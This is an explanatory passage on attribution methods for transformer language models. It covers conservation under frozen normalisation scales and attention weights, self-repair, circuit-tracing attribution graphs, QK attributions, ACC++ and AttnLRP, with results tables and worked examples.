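Ali and colleagues first checked conservation by comparing a model's output score with the sum of the attribution scores over its input embeddings. They tested a sentiment classifier trained on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, and a graph transformer trained to recognise MNIST digits cut into small patches. With attention weights and normalisation scales both frozen, the sums followed the outputs closely, and the researchers attributed the remaining gaps to biases. Plain gradient times input did much worse, and on MNIST its sums were almost anticorrelated with the outputs.

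Two further tests checked whether the scores identify the inputs that matter. The activation test started from an empty input, with every word replaced by an "unknown" token, and restored the words from the highest score down. It measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, which is larger if the important words are restored first. The pruning test removed words from the smallest absolute score up and measured how far the logits moved; a smaller change is better. For graphs, the tests added and removed nodes instead of words.

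The activation results separate the two modifications:

| Dataset | Gradient times input | Attention frozen | Scale frozen | Both frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| SST-2 film-review sentences | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Tweets, emotion | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Tweets, hate speech | 0.772 | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.838 |
| Tweets, sentiment | 0.651 | 0.668 | 0.710 | 0.713 |
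| MELD dialogue, sentiment | 0.591 | 0.594 | 0.632 | 0.635 |
| SEMAINE dialogue, emotion | 0.529 | 0.544 | 0.593 | 0.606 |
| BACE molecules | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.707 |
| MNIST digits | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| Mean | 0.728 | 0.737 | 0.777 | 0.783 |

Freezing the scale accounts for most of the gain. Freezing only the scale raised the mean by 0.049, compared with 0.009 for freezing only attention and 0.055 for freezing both. In the pruning test, freezing the scale helped on all nine datasets, for example lowering the error on hate-speech tweets from 6.69 to 5.02, while freezing only attention made the results slightly worse on three. Freezing both gave the best result on every dataset in both tests.

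The MNIST results are a reason not to read too much into conservation, because each output's total can be badly wrong while the order of the inputs is nearly right. Gradient times input failed the conservation check most badly on MNIST, yet it ranked the image patches almost as well as the corrected method. Random scores reached only 0.324.

These models were also classifiers, not text generators, and the graph transformers had only two layers. The implementation, like other early ones, left out the MLP layers, so the tests did not cover a complete backward pass.

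Ali and colleagues also used the method to look for gender bias in DistilBERT, a small public language model fine-tuned for sentiment. They took the difference between the positive and negative outputs as the target and collected the scores of names in the review sentences. The usual approach puts different names into template sentences, which may be unlike anything the model saw in training. Male and female names had similar distributions of scores, but the names "lee", "barry" and "coen" pushed most strongly towards positive sentiment, and "chan", "saddam hussein" and "castro" were among the strongest towards negative sentiment. This analysis relies on the sign and size of each score, so a collapse at layer normalisation would matter more here than in a ranking.

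Later evidence from larger language models also favours freezing. Edin and colleagues removed the frozen scale from their own method, which also changes the backward pass through products and softmax, and tested five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on six text-classification and question-answering datasets. They measured how much the prediction degrades when the top-scoring tokens are removed, and how well it is preserved when only those tokens remain. Without freezing, the first score got worse in 22 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, and the second in 29. For Llama-3.2-1B on the question-answering set BoolQ, the first score fell from 0.69 to 0.36. Most of the exceptions came from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, where removing the frozen scale improved the first score on five of the six datasets. Edin and colleagues don't explain why.

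### When the scale responds

The objection to freezing is that the scale isn't constant. If we remove a component, the model recomputes the scale, which changes the output. Freezing omits this effect, which gradient times input includes.

How much it throws away has a simple form. Suppose a component writes the vector $c$ into the stream, whose centred value is $\tilde{x}$. With $\epsilon = 0$, and for a target $f$ that is linear in the normalised vector, the derivative above gives

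$$R_{\text{ordinary}}(c) = R_{\text{frozen}}(c) - q(c)\, f, \qquad q(c) = \frac{c \cdot \tilde{x}}{\tilde{x} \cdot \tilde{x}}.$$

The number $q(c)$ is the component's share of the stream's squared length. The shares of all components sum to one, so the deductions add up to exactly $f$, which causes the collapse. In the example, the shares are 9/14, 1/14 and 4/14. The entry of 3 loses most of its score because it makes up most of the vector's squared length.

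Rushing and Nanda (2024) observed an effect corresponding to this deduction in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They studied self-repair, the tendency of a model to compensate when researchers knock out a component. They measured it as the gap between the actual change in the correct token's logit and the change expected from the head's direct effect, which is its score with the final scale frozen. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2 when they replace the head's output, the self-repair is 0.3. Part of the self-repair came from layer normalisation, although they had expected nearly all of it to come from later heads and MLP layers.

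For a head with nothing downstream except the final normalisation, they derive

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) \text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'} \, \Delta \text{DE},$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the scales before and after the intervention and $\Delta \text{DE}$ is the change in direct effect. A head's output usually points partly along the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. $S'$ is then smaller than $S$, and the remaining logits are amplified by $S/S'$. With a logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. For a small component set to zero, $S/S' - 1$ is approximately $q(c)$, so the amplification is the same quantity that gradient times input deducts and freezing leaves out.

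Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for a last-layer head in the language model Pythia-160M over a million tokens of text. Among the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, the ratio was above 1 for 91% when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, for 99% when they used an average output, and for all of them when they used zero. For another head in that layer, setting the output to zero could raise the correct logit although the head's direct effect was positive. Pythia's attention and MLP layers work in parallel, so only the final normalisation could have caused this.

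Across several models, they estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, which they treat as evidence that the mechanism exists rather than as a precise measurement. Self-repair varied so much between tokens that they capped each token's percentage at 0 and 100. They note that an average of 30% could partly mean that the repair exceeds the whole direct effect in 30% of cases.

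Baroni and colleagues tested the frozen scale in GPT-2 small. For every attention head, they subtracted its output from the final residual stream, recomputed the normalisation and compared the change in the correct logit with the frozen-scale score. Over 1,000 text sequences, the average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. The comparison is demanding because subtracting a head tends to disturb the scale more than other interventions do. It also includes heads with little direct effect on the correct token, whose removal changes the logit mainly through the scale.

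They then removed the problem from the model itself by replacing the scales of GPT-2 models with fixed averages, one normalisation at a time, and fine-tuning after each replacement. The loss on held-out text rose by less than 0.1 for every model size. In the resulting version of GPT-2 small, the error was zero, as it must be when the scale is fixed. However, attribution patching did not become significantly more accurate. Its ordinary gradient already includes the scale's first-order response, so this result suggests that the curvature of layer normalisation is not the main source of its errors.

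In the three-entry example, neither score predicts removal well:

| Entry set to zero | Gradient times input | Frozen scale | Actual drop in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.926 | 0.164 |
| −1 | 0.055 | 0.154 | 0.091 |
| −2 | −0.088 | 0.309 | 0.016 |
| All three | 0 | 1.389 | 1.389 |

The frozen scores are too high for each single entry, because layer normalisation rescales the remaining entries to compensate when one is removed. But they are exactly right for removing all three together, where gradient times input predicts no change. A single component in a large model makes up a much smaller share of the stream than one entry does here, and when the share is small enough, gradient times input accurately predicts the effect of removal at this step. Freezing still does better on the input-removal tests, possibly because they remove many tokens in succession and replace each with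 another token's embedding, so the stream keeps roughly its usual length.

Freezing therefore correctly shows how the model's output divides among its components, given the scale the model actually used. It overstates the effect of removing a component that helps the target and points along the stream. If the component instead points against the stream, removing it lengthens the stream and shrinks the other logits, so the frozen score understates the drop. The size of the error also depends on the target. On the indirect-object task the logit difference averages 3.56, so a ratio of 1.02 would restore only about 0.07, compared with 0.2 for a single logit of 10.

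A component can also affect the output only through the scale. If it writes a large vector in a direction that the unembedding ignores, it increases the norm of the residual stream, which shrinks all the logits and makes the model less certain. Freezing the final scale gives the component's direct route a score of zero. GPT-2 seems to contain such components. Other researchers had proposed that certain "confidence neurons" work through layer normalisation, and Baroni and colleagues found these neurons inactive after removing it.

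Whether to count the scale's response depends partly on one's view of the intervention. Rushing and Nanda regard this kind of self-repair as a side effect of pushing the model into states it never normally enters, and they suggest either avoiding replacement by zero or freezing layer normalisation during the intervention too. If the final scale is frozen in both the attribution and the intervention, a head's score for its direct route exactly matches the intervention's effect. Rushing and Nanda consider imperfect self-repair tolerable for finding circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest and stay at the top even with a large proportional error. Such errors may still cause a circuit to wrongly include or leave out components near the cut-off.

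## Attention with its weights held fixed

An attention head multiplies attention weights by values. Because both depend on the head's input, gradient-times-input scores don't sum to the head's output. Ali and colleagues calculated the difference.

Write a head's output at position $i$ as $y_i = \sum_j A_{ij} x_j$, leaving out the value and output matrices, which are linear and don't affect the argument. Let $s_{ij}$ be the attention score for the pair. If we add up gradient times input over everything that enters the head, on the query side and on the key side, we get

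$$\sum R(\text{inputs}) = \sum_i R(y_i) + 2 \sum_i \mathrm{Cov}_i(s_{ij}, x_j)^{\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_i}.$$

$\mathrm{Cov}_i$ is the covariance between scores and inputs across the positions $j$, with the attention weights $A_{ij}$ as probabilities. It is rarely zero, because the head computes the scores from those same inputs.

Ali and colleagues prove the equation for scores and inputs that average zero. The scaling argument from layer normalisation proves it without that assumption. Multiplying all the inputs by $t$ multiplies the values by $t$ and the scores by $t^2$, because each score is the product of a query and a key. The change in the values accounts for $R(y_i)$. The change in the weights accounts for the covariance, which has a factor of 2 because the scores scale as $t^2$.

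For example, suppose two positions hold the numbers 10 and 0, the query is 1, and the score is 0.2 times the query times the input. The scores are then 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 8.81. Gradient times input assigns 10.91 to the 10 and 2.10 to the query, for a total of 13.01. This total exceeds the output by 4.20, which is twice the covariance.

The rule that Ali and colleagues propose is to freeze the weights. The head becomes a weighted sum of values, and the proportional rule applies:

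$$R(x_j) = \sum_i \frac{A_{ij} x_j}{\sum_k A_{ik} x_k} \, R(y_i)$$

Holding the weights fixed takes one call to `detach` on the softmax output. The 10 now scores 8.81 and the query scores 0, even though the query affects the output. Setting it to zero gives both positions equal weight and lowers the output by 3.81, to 5.

On the classifiers that Ali and colleagues tested, freezing the attention weights improved the scores much less than freezing the normalisation scale did. Freezing the attention weights has still become standard in circuit research because it makes each head a linear function of the residual stream.

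### From a model to a graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic rely on this linearity to trace how a model arrives at one output token on one prompt. They applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The method produces an attribution graph in four steps.

They begin by replacing the MLP layers with transcoders. A transcoder reads the residual stream $x^\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and computes the activations of a large set of features:

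$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell \, x^\ell)$$

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Each feature then writes a fixed vector multiplied by its activation, and the sum of these vectors approximates the MLP layer's output. Training minimises the error of this approximation plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and its average reconstruction error is about 11.5%. The corresponding figures for Claude 3.5 Haiku are 30 million features, 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

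Transcoders solve the problem that a GELU neuron's gate changes with its input, which complicates the backward pass. Every active transcoder feature is a node of the graph, and the backward pass from a later node stops there, so no gradient has to go through an MLP layer. JumpReLU has a slope of 1 above its threshold, so an active feature's activation equals its pre-activation, the input to JumpReLU.

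Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. This shortens the graphs. On an analogy prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for transcoders that write to a single layer. With single-layer transcoders, one path was seven "Copenhagen" features in a row, each activating the next. The shorter graph is easier to read but may be less accurate. The single-layer graph also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other, and if the original model does the same, the cross-layer graph does not show it.

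The next step freezes the attention weights and normalisation scales at the values they had when the original model processed the prompt.

Error nodes make up for what the transcoders miss. Without them, the errors compound from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of the 18-layer model with the largest transcoder, the resulting model's top prediction matched the original's on only half of the test prompts, though they had left out prompts on which the model was very confident. For a single prompt, they can add back the difference between each MLP output and its reconstruction as a constant, so that the corrected model reproduces every activation and logit of the original on that prompt.

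An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops there. In one example, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't find out what had activated the features related to refusal.

The last step computes the edges. The nodes are token embeddings, active features, error nodes and output logits. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

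$$E_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the derivative of the target's pre-activation with respect to it in the frozen model. This is gradient times input again, applied between two nodes that only linear operations connect.

### Edges as sums over paths

A feature can influence a later one along many routes, and the weight $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum over all of them. Let $d_{s,\ell}$ be the vector that feature $s$ writes at layer $\ell$ and $e_t$ the encoder vector with which feature $t$ reads the stream. Then

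$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_\ell e_t^{\top} J_\ell \, d_{s,\ell}, \qquad J_\ell = \sum_{\text{paths } p} \; \prod_{\text{steps of } p} \pi.$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ maps a change in the stream at the source's layer and position to the resulting change at the target's. A path takes one step $\pi$ per layer. A residual step leaves the position and the vector unchanged, so $\pi$ is the identity matrix. An attention step moves from position $j$ to position $i$ through a head $h$, and $\pi$ is $A^h_{ij} W_O^h W_V^h$, the frozen attention weight times the head's output and value matrices. Frozen normalisation scales contribute only constant factors.

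Suppose a feature with activation 4 sits two attention layers below a target feature at a later position. A head in the lower layer attends from the target's position to the source's with weight 0.5, and its matrices carry the source's output to the target's input with strength 2. A head in the upper layer does the same with weight 0.3 and strength 1. If no other head matters, there are two paths. One goes through the lower head and then the upper layer's residual connection, and contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1. The other goes through the lower layer's residual connection and then the upper head, and contributes 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. So $w_{s \to t}$ is 1.3, and the edge is 4 × 1.3 = 5.2.

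Real models have far too many paths to list. With 12 heads per layer, a path has 13 options at each layer (one of the heads or the residual connection), so there are 371,293 possible sequences across five layers, before counting token positions. An ordinary backward pass computes the sum of all the paths without separating them. Ameisen and colleagues run one backward pass per target node, so the computation grows linearly with the number of active features.

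In the frozen model, the stream at any point is a sum of vectors that started at embeddings, features or error nodes and travelled along these paths. The pre-activation $h_t$ is the product of that stream with $e_t$, and therefore

$$h_t = \sum_s E_{s \to t}.$$

A feature with incoming edges of 5.2, 1.5 and −0.7 has a pre-activation of 6.0. If that exceeds the threshold, the feature's activation is also 6.0. Conservation therefore holds exactly at each feature. Error nodes absorb part of the total, much as biases do in LRP.

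### Testing the frozen model

The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The attribution graph shows three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its initial at the right place in the acronym, and these raise the logit of "DAG". To test this, Ameisen and colleagues set the features for one word to the negative of their original activations and ran the rest of the model. The features for that word's initial became weaker, as expected from the graph.

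This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the researchers also froze the attention weights during the experiment. A direct edge between two features is then a linear effect that the experiment simply measures again, so it is nearly certain to pass. The researchers acknowledge this and regard effects further along the chain as the real test. They also chose the range of layers where each intervention had the largest effect on the logit. Setting features to zero was often not enough to change an output, so they had to push them to negative multiples of their original values.

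Ameisen and colleagues also ran a stricter test that was not limited to particular mechanisms. They perturbed the frozen model and the original in the same way at one token position and compared the resulting changes in later layers. The perturbations were random directions, the encoder vectors of features, and changes to an earlier feature. One layer after the intervention, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Across different starting layers and kinds of perturbation, the similarity for the largest transcoder was roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

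If a predicted vector has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the actual one, its normalised squared error is at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, whatever its length. So at this stage the error seems to come almost entirely from the direction of the change. Over later layers the direction gradually gets worse, while the error in size becomes what Ameisen and colleagues call catastrophic. Larger transcoders, which reconstruct activations better, did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size.

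Ameisen and colleagues suspect the frozen normalisation scales, which can't grow to dampen a disturbance that lengthens the residual stream vector. The same limitation makes frozen scores poor predictors of the effect of removing a component, but here the error can build up over many layers. The researchers didn't test this explanation by letting the scales adjust to the disturbance.

The comparison froze the attention weights in both models, so it contains no error from changes in those weights. It also could not detect whether a perturbation would have changed where the original model's heads attend.

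### What frozen weights leave out

Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". In the attribution graph, features for the word "Sally" have direct edges to features that promote saying "Sally" and to the "Sally" logit. The graph is correct, but it doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

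In small models, researchers had already explained this behaviour by induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came after it. Here the current word is "Aunt", and "Sally" followed it the first time. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might be a step backward on this example, since older methods could explain it.

A multiple-choice question shows how much this can matter. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended and offered 1776 as option A, 1945 as option B and 1865 as option C. The model answered B. The graph traces this answer to the letter "B" in the question and to a feature that is active on the tokens after it. It does not show how the model knew that 1945 was right, because that knowledge affected the answer by directing attention to option B.

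Freezing the attention weights can also make an input look irrelevant. In the acronym graph, the word "National" has hardly any influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues guess that it acts mainly by influencing attention. If so, its score would be near zero no matter how much the answer depended on it.

### Splitting the attention score into feature pairs

Four months later, the same group published a way to recover the missing part. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the attention score, before the softmax. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the stream at the query position for a fixed key position and the other way round. If we write each of the two streams as a sum of features, the score splits into one term for each pair:

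$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n a_m \, b_n \; v_m^{\top} W_{QK} \, v_n$$

Here $a_m$ and $b_n$ are feature activations at the query position $i$ and the key position $j$, $v_m$ and $v_n$ are those features' vectors, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Further terms involve constants and reconstruction errors on either side, and all the terms together sum exactly to the score.

Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions. Each one belongs to a pair of features jointly, so the method doesn't need a rule like the halving rule to divide a product between its factors. However, a single score has 10,000 terms when each position has a hundred active features.

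When Kamath and colleagues changed the aunt's name to Mary Sue and ended the prompt with "Aunt Mary", the model answered "Sue". Two interactions stood out. A query feature for "Mary" matched a key feature for tokens that follow "Mary", and features for the name of an aunt or uncle matched each other. With invented numbers, the terms might look like this:

| | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of aunt or uncle |
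|---|---|---|
| Query: "Mary" | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Query: name of aunt or uncle | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The cross terms are small, as they were in the model. If the head were detecting a single property that both kinds of feature expressed, the table would have rank one, and the product of the cross terms, 0.1 × 0.2, would equal 3.0 × 2.0. It doesn't, so the head attends to "Sue" for at least two independent reasons.

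### Finding the heads behind an edge

Explaining a head's attention is useful only if we know that the head mattered. The edges of the original graph don't show whether it did, because each edge is a sum over an enormous number of paths through different heads. Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by making every edge span only one layer.

To do this they replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at every layer. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, whereas an autoencoder only describes the stream at one point. With features at every layer, no edge can pass through a chain of heads, and the part of an edge that runs through attention is a sum with one term per head:

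$$\sum_h a_s \, a_t \left( v_t^{\top} W_O^h W_V^h v_s \right) A^h_{ij}$$

Each term is the head's loading on the edge. Researchers can identify the heads with the largest loadings and then look at those heads' QK attributions.

The drawback is that edges between neighbouring layers now also pass through the MLP layer, which transcoders had bypassed. Attribution through that layer is no longer linear and may hold only very close to the prompt in question. Kamath and colleagues also tried training autoencoders on the outputs of the attention layers and, separately, replacing attention layers with a kind of transcoder. In both cases, so much reconstruction error accumulated across layers that error nodes dominated the graphs.

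The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since tried the replacement approach, adding interpretable attention units to circuit tracing alongside transcoders for the MLP layers. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, users of that interpretability platform can generate graphs that include these units for the small language model Qwen3-1.7B.

### Changing where the heads look

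On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads with large loadings seemed to combine a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles. They relied on an earlier step in which other heads, at the word "Sally", searched for a title before the name and copied the information that it was "Aunt".

Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "name of aunt or uncle" feature on "Sally" only where the chosen heads computed their attention scores, without changing what the heads would copy. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

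To get this effect, they had to intervene on about 3% to 10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the remaining heads. They suspect that without freezing, later heads start attending to "Sally" when the first ones stop, much as GPT-2's Backup Name Mover Heads take over. In this case, freezing attention made the mechanism look easier to disrupt than it was.

For the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads responded to "correct answer" features on the key side. These heads tended to attend to correct answers in any text, and more strongly when the context called for choosing an option. The researchers tested this mechanism by suppressing those features on option B and adding them to A or C. They report that the results supported it. They couldn't explain how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from the question.

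The heads that carry an edge can matter more than the edge's source. In one case, the model answered yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. For both questions, features on the word "banana" fed the features that led to the answer, and the small differences between them didn't explain why the answers differed. The answers differed because different heads carried the information. In one group of heads, the pair of "yellow" and "banana" raised the attention score and the pair of "red" and "banana" lowered it. In another group, these effects were reversed. When Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" with "red" in the query input of these heads alone, the model's answer changed from yes to no.

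These experiments test more than the earlier ones because the attention weights were free to change. But they are case studies on single prompts, and the researchers chose the heads and features after inspecting the graphs. The experiments do not measure how often the method finds a mechanism that passes such a test.

### Competition between positions

QK attributions explain attention scores, but the attention weight on a position also depends on the scores of the other positions. Suppose a head can attend to ten positions and one of them scores 5. If the other nine all score 0, the first position receives a weight of 0.94. If one of those nine scores 5 instead, the first position's weight falls to 0.49, although every term in its score is unchanged.

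A feature pair that adds the same amount to the score at every position, even an amount as large as 10, has no effect because the softmax cancels it. Kamath and colleagues recognise that explaining why a head attended to one position can require explaining why it ignored others. Their method gives the terms for every position, including the negative ones, but researchers have to search through them by hand to find the ones that determined where the head attended.

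ACC++, a method that Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduced in February 2026, takes this competition into account. It needs neither transcoders nor autoencoders. Instead it splits each head's query-key matrix $\Omega$ by singular value decomposition:

$$\Omega = \sum_k \sigma_k \, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each channel $k$ compares the direction $u_k$ at the query position with the direction $v_k$ at the key position. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) also splits the query-key space into interpretable low-rank parts, and finds that high attention scores arise when query and key features align in these parts.

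For ACC++, a candidate signal is what one earlier component writes into one channel. A head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small has 64 channels and about 118 components before it, which makes roughly 7,500 candidates on each side. Each candidate contributes an amount $c_j$ to the score at every position $j$. The method then measures its effect on the attention weight at the chosen position $p$ with integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input:

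$$\mathrm{IG} = \int_0^1 A_p(t) \left( c_p - \sum_j A_j(t) \, c_j \right) dt$$

$A(t)$ is the softmax of the scores after multiplying them by $t$. The bracket is the candidate's contribution at the chosen position minus its weighted average over all positions, so a candidate that adds 10 to every score gets zero. At $t = 0$ the head attends equally to all $n$ positions, so the candidates' shares add up to $A_p - 1/n$, the amount by which the actual weight exceeds the uniform weight.

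ACC++ removes candidates in order of their share until the attention weight falls below a threshold, set at 1.5 to 2.5 times $1/n$. The removed candidates become edges of the graph. The procedure starts from components that affect the answer directly and repeats for every head it reaches. The whole process takes a single forward pass.

ACC, the older version of the method, used a linear substitute for the softmax. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, its graphs averaged 205 nodes and 639 edges, compared with 85 nodes and 154 edges for ACC++. In the larger model Gemma-2 2B, the number of edges fell from 7,086 to 215. Franco and colleagues also tested whether the signals affect the output. Removing some of them changed task performance much more than removing random signals did, while the residual stream hardly changed.

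The signals are harder to interpret than the features of a trained dictionary. Franco and colleagues had a language model write a description of each signal, then tested whether the description fitted the texts that triggered the signal better than it fitted random ones. 63% of the signals passed in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

Even so, the signals showed that one of GPT-2's Name Mover Heads finds the indirect object differently depending on whether it is the first name in the sentence, as in "When Mary and John went to the store", or the second. The head finds the second name through a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". That signal would point to the wrong name when the indirect object comes first, and the head then relies on more general cues about repeated structures. A graph with frozen weights would probably miss this difference, because it would show the same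 head copying the right name in both cases.

ACC++ has the opposite gap from the original attribution graphs. Its edges show why heads attended where they did but don't follow the content the heads copied. ACC++ also stops at MLP layers. If one wrote a signal, the graph includes the layer but not what caused it to write that signal.

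## Passing attribution through the softmax

A backward pass with frozen attention weights assigns nothing to the query-key path. In the earlier two-position example, the query received an attribution of 0, although setting it to zero lowered the output by 3.81. QK attributions and ACC++ recover the missing part by analysing the attention scores separately. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi et al., 2024) instead uses a single backward pass, which divides the attribution of a head's output between the values and the attention weights, then passes the weights' share through the softmax to the queries and keys.

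### The softmax rule

For one query position, the softmax turns attention scores $s_i$ into weights $A_i = e^{s_i} / \sum_k e^{s_k}$. Raising one score raises its own weight and lowers all the others:

$$\frac{\partial A_j}{\partial s_i} = A_j (\delta_{ij} - A_i),$$

with $\delta_{ij}$ defined as for layer normalisation. The local form of gradient times input multiplies this derivative by $s_i / A_j$ and by the attribution $R(A_j)$, then sums over $j$. The factor $A_j$ cancels, which leaves

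$$R(s_i) = s_i \Big( R(A_i) - A_i \sum_j R(A_j) \Big).$$

The bracket is the attribution that weight $i$ received minus what it would have received if the total had been divided in proportion to the weights. If the content at every position is equally useful, every bracket is zero and the attention scores receive no attribution, which is reasonable because it doesn't matter where the head attends.

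Achtibat and colleagues derive the rule from a first-order Taylor expansion at the actual attention scores. Arras and colleagues later proved that it is the same as gradient times input, so the softmax needs no special code. The only change inside the attention layer is the halving rule for its two products. On BERT, this version ran almost twice as fast as the original toolbox, which replaces the backward function of every layer. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the same gradient form to find which input variables a forecasting transformer relies on.

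Suppose the attention scores are 2 and 0, which gives weights of 0.881 and 0.119, and that the first weight carries an attribution of 1 and the second none. The first score then receives 2 × (1 − 0.881) = 0.238 and the second receives 0. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the weights as they were, but changes the attributions:

| Attention scores | Weights | Attribution of first score | Attribution of second score | Total |
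|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 0.881 and 0.119 | 0.238 | 0 | 0.238 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.881 and 0.119 | 0.358 | −0.119 | 0.238 |

Adding a constant to every attention score leaves the total unchanged because the brackets sum to zero. It changes the split because the rule multiplies each bracket by its own score, so the split depends on the scores' arbitrary zero point.

Real heads can have such shifts, for example when all the keys share a component. A shared component that adds 1 would still move 0.06 of attribution from the second key to the first in this example under the halving rule. The two changes cancel on the query side.

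### Where the rest goes

The two attention scores received only 0.238 of the original 1. The other 0.762 went to the constant term of the Taylor expansion, which the backward pass does not follow further. In the expansion around the scores 2 and 0, the linear terms contribute 0.210 to the first weight and the constant term contributes 0.671. Dividing both by the weight, 0.881, gives the two shares.

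Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by comparing it with the bias of a linear layer. When all the scores are zero, the softmax still gives each of $N$ positions a weight of $1/N$, and no input is responsible for that. This argument explains 0.5 of the 0.671. The remaining 0.171 does depend on the inputs. It is approximation error, which arises because the softmax curve flattens as the first score rises from 0 to 2, so the slope at 2 understates the whole rise. Integrated gradients, which ACC++ uses, follow the curve from the start and would attribute 0.381 of the weight to the scores instead of 0.210.

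Earlier versions of LRP forced the softmax to conserve attribution. Some passed each weight's attribution straight to its own attention score, and others divided the constant term equally among the scores. Both can assign attribution to a score of zero, because such a score still produces a positive weight. The next step divides that attribution among query-key products that sum to zero, so the fractions explode. When Achtibat and colleagues tried both versions on Llama 2 7B with a passage about Mount Everest, the attributions reached magnitudes of $10^{15}$. With their own rule, the attributions stayed between −4 and 4.

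The rule avoids the explosion because it multiplies by the score $s_i$, so a score of zero always receives zero attribution. The same factor makes the split of attribution between scores depend on their arbitrary zero point.

### One attribution through a whole head

In the two-position example, the inputs are 10 and 0, the attention scores are 2 and 0, and the output is 8.81. AttnLRP handles the head in three steps:

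1. The output is a sum of weights times values. The product of 0.881 and 10 supplies all of it, so this product carries the full 8.81. The halving rule gives 4.40 to the value and 4.40 to the attention weight.
2. The softmax passes 0.238 of the weight's 4.40 to the first attention score, which is 1.05. The constant term absorbs the other 3.35.
3. The attention score is the product of query and key, so each receives half of the 1.05, or 0.52.

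The 10 serves as both value and key, so it collects 4.93.

| | The 10 | The query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 10.91 | 2.10 | 13.01 |
| Weights frozen | 8.81 | 0 | 8.81 |
| AttnLRP | 4.93 | 0.52 | 5.45 |
| Drop in output when set to zero | 8.81 | 3.81 | |

AttnLRP assigns the query some attribution, but far less than the effect of removing the query. For a single head, the method amounts to gradient times input with the value path multiplied by one half and the query-key path by one quarter.

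The halving compounds across layers, because attribution along the value path halves at each head but passes through residual connections in full. Content that moved through two heads in a row gets a quarter of the attribution it would get with frozen weights. AttnLRP can therefore rank the input tokens differently from the frozen rule even where the query-key path contributes almost nothing.

### The 2024 tests

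Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on models that are now several generations old. On Llama 2 7B, they replaced token embeddings with zeros in order of attribution, once starting from the highest and once from the lowest. They then measured the gap between the average logits in the two runs, where a larger gap indicates better attributions. On a question-answering dataset, they checked how often the token with the highest attribution was within the correct answer.

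| Model and test | Gradient times input | Weights frozen | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews (gap) | 0.12 | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| Llama 2 7B, next word on Wikipedia (gap) | 0.18 | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, token in answer | 56% | 50% | 96% |
| Flan-T5-XL, token in answer | 60% | 91% | 94% |

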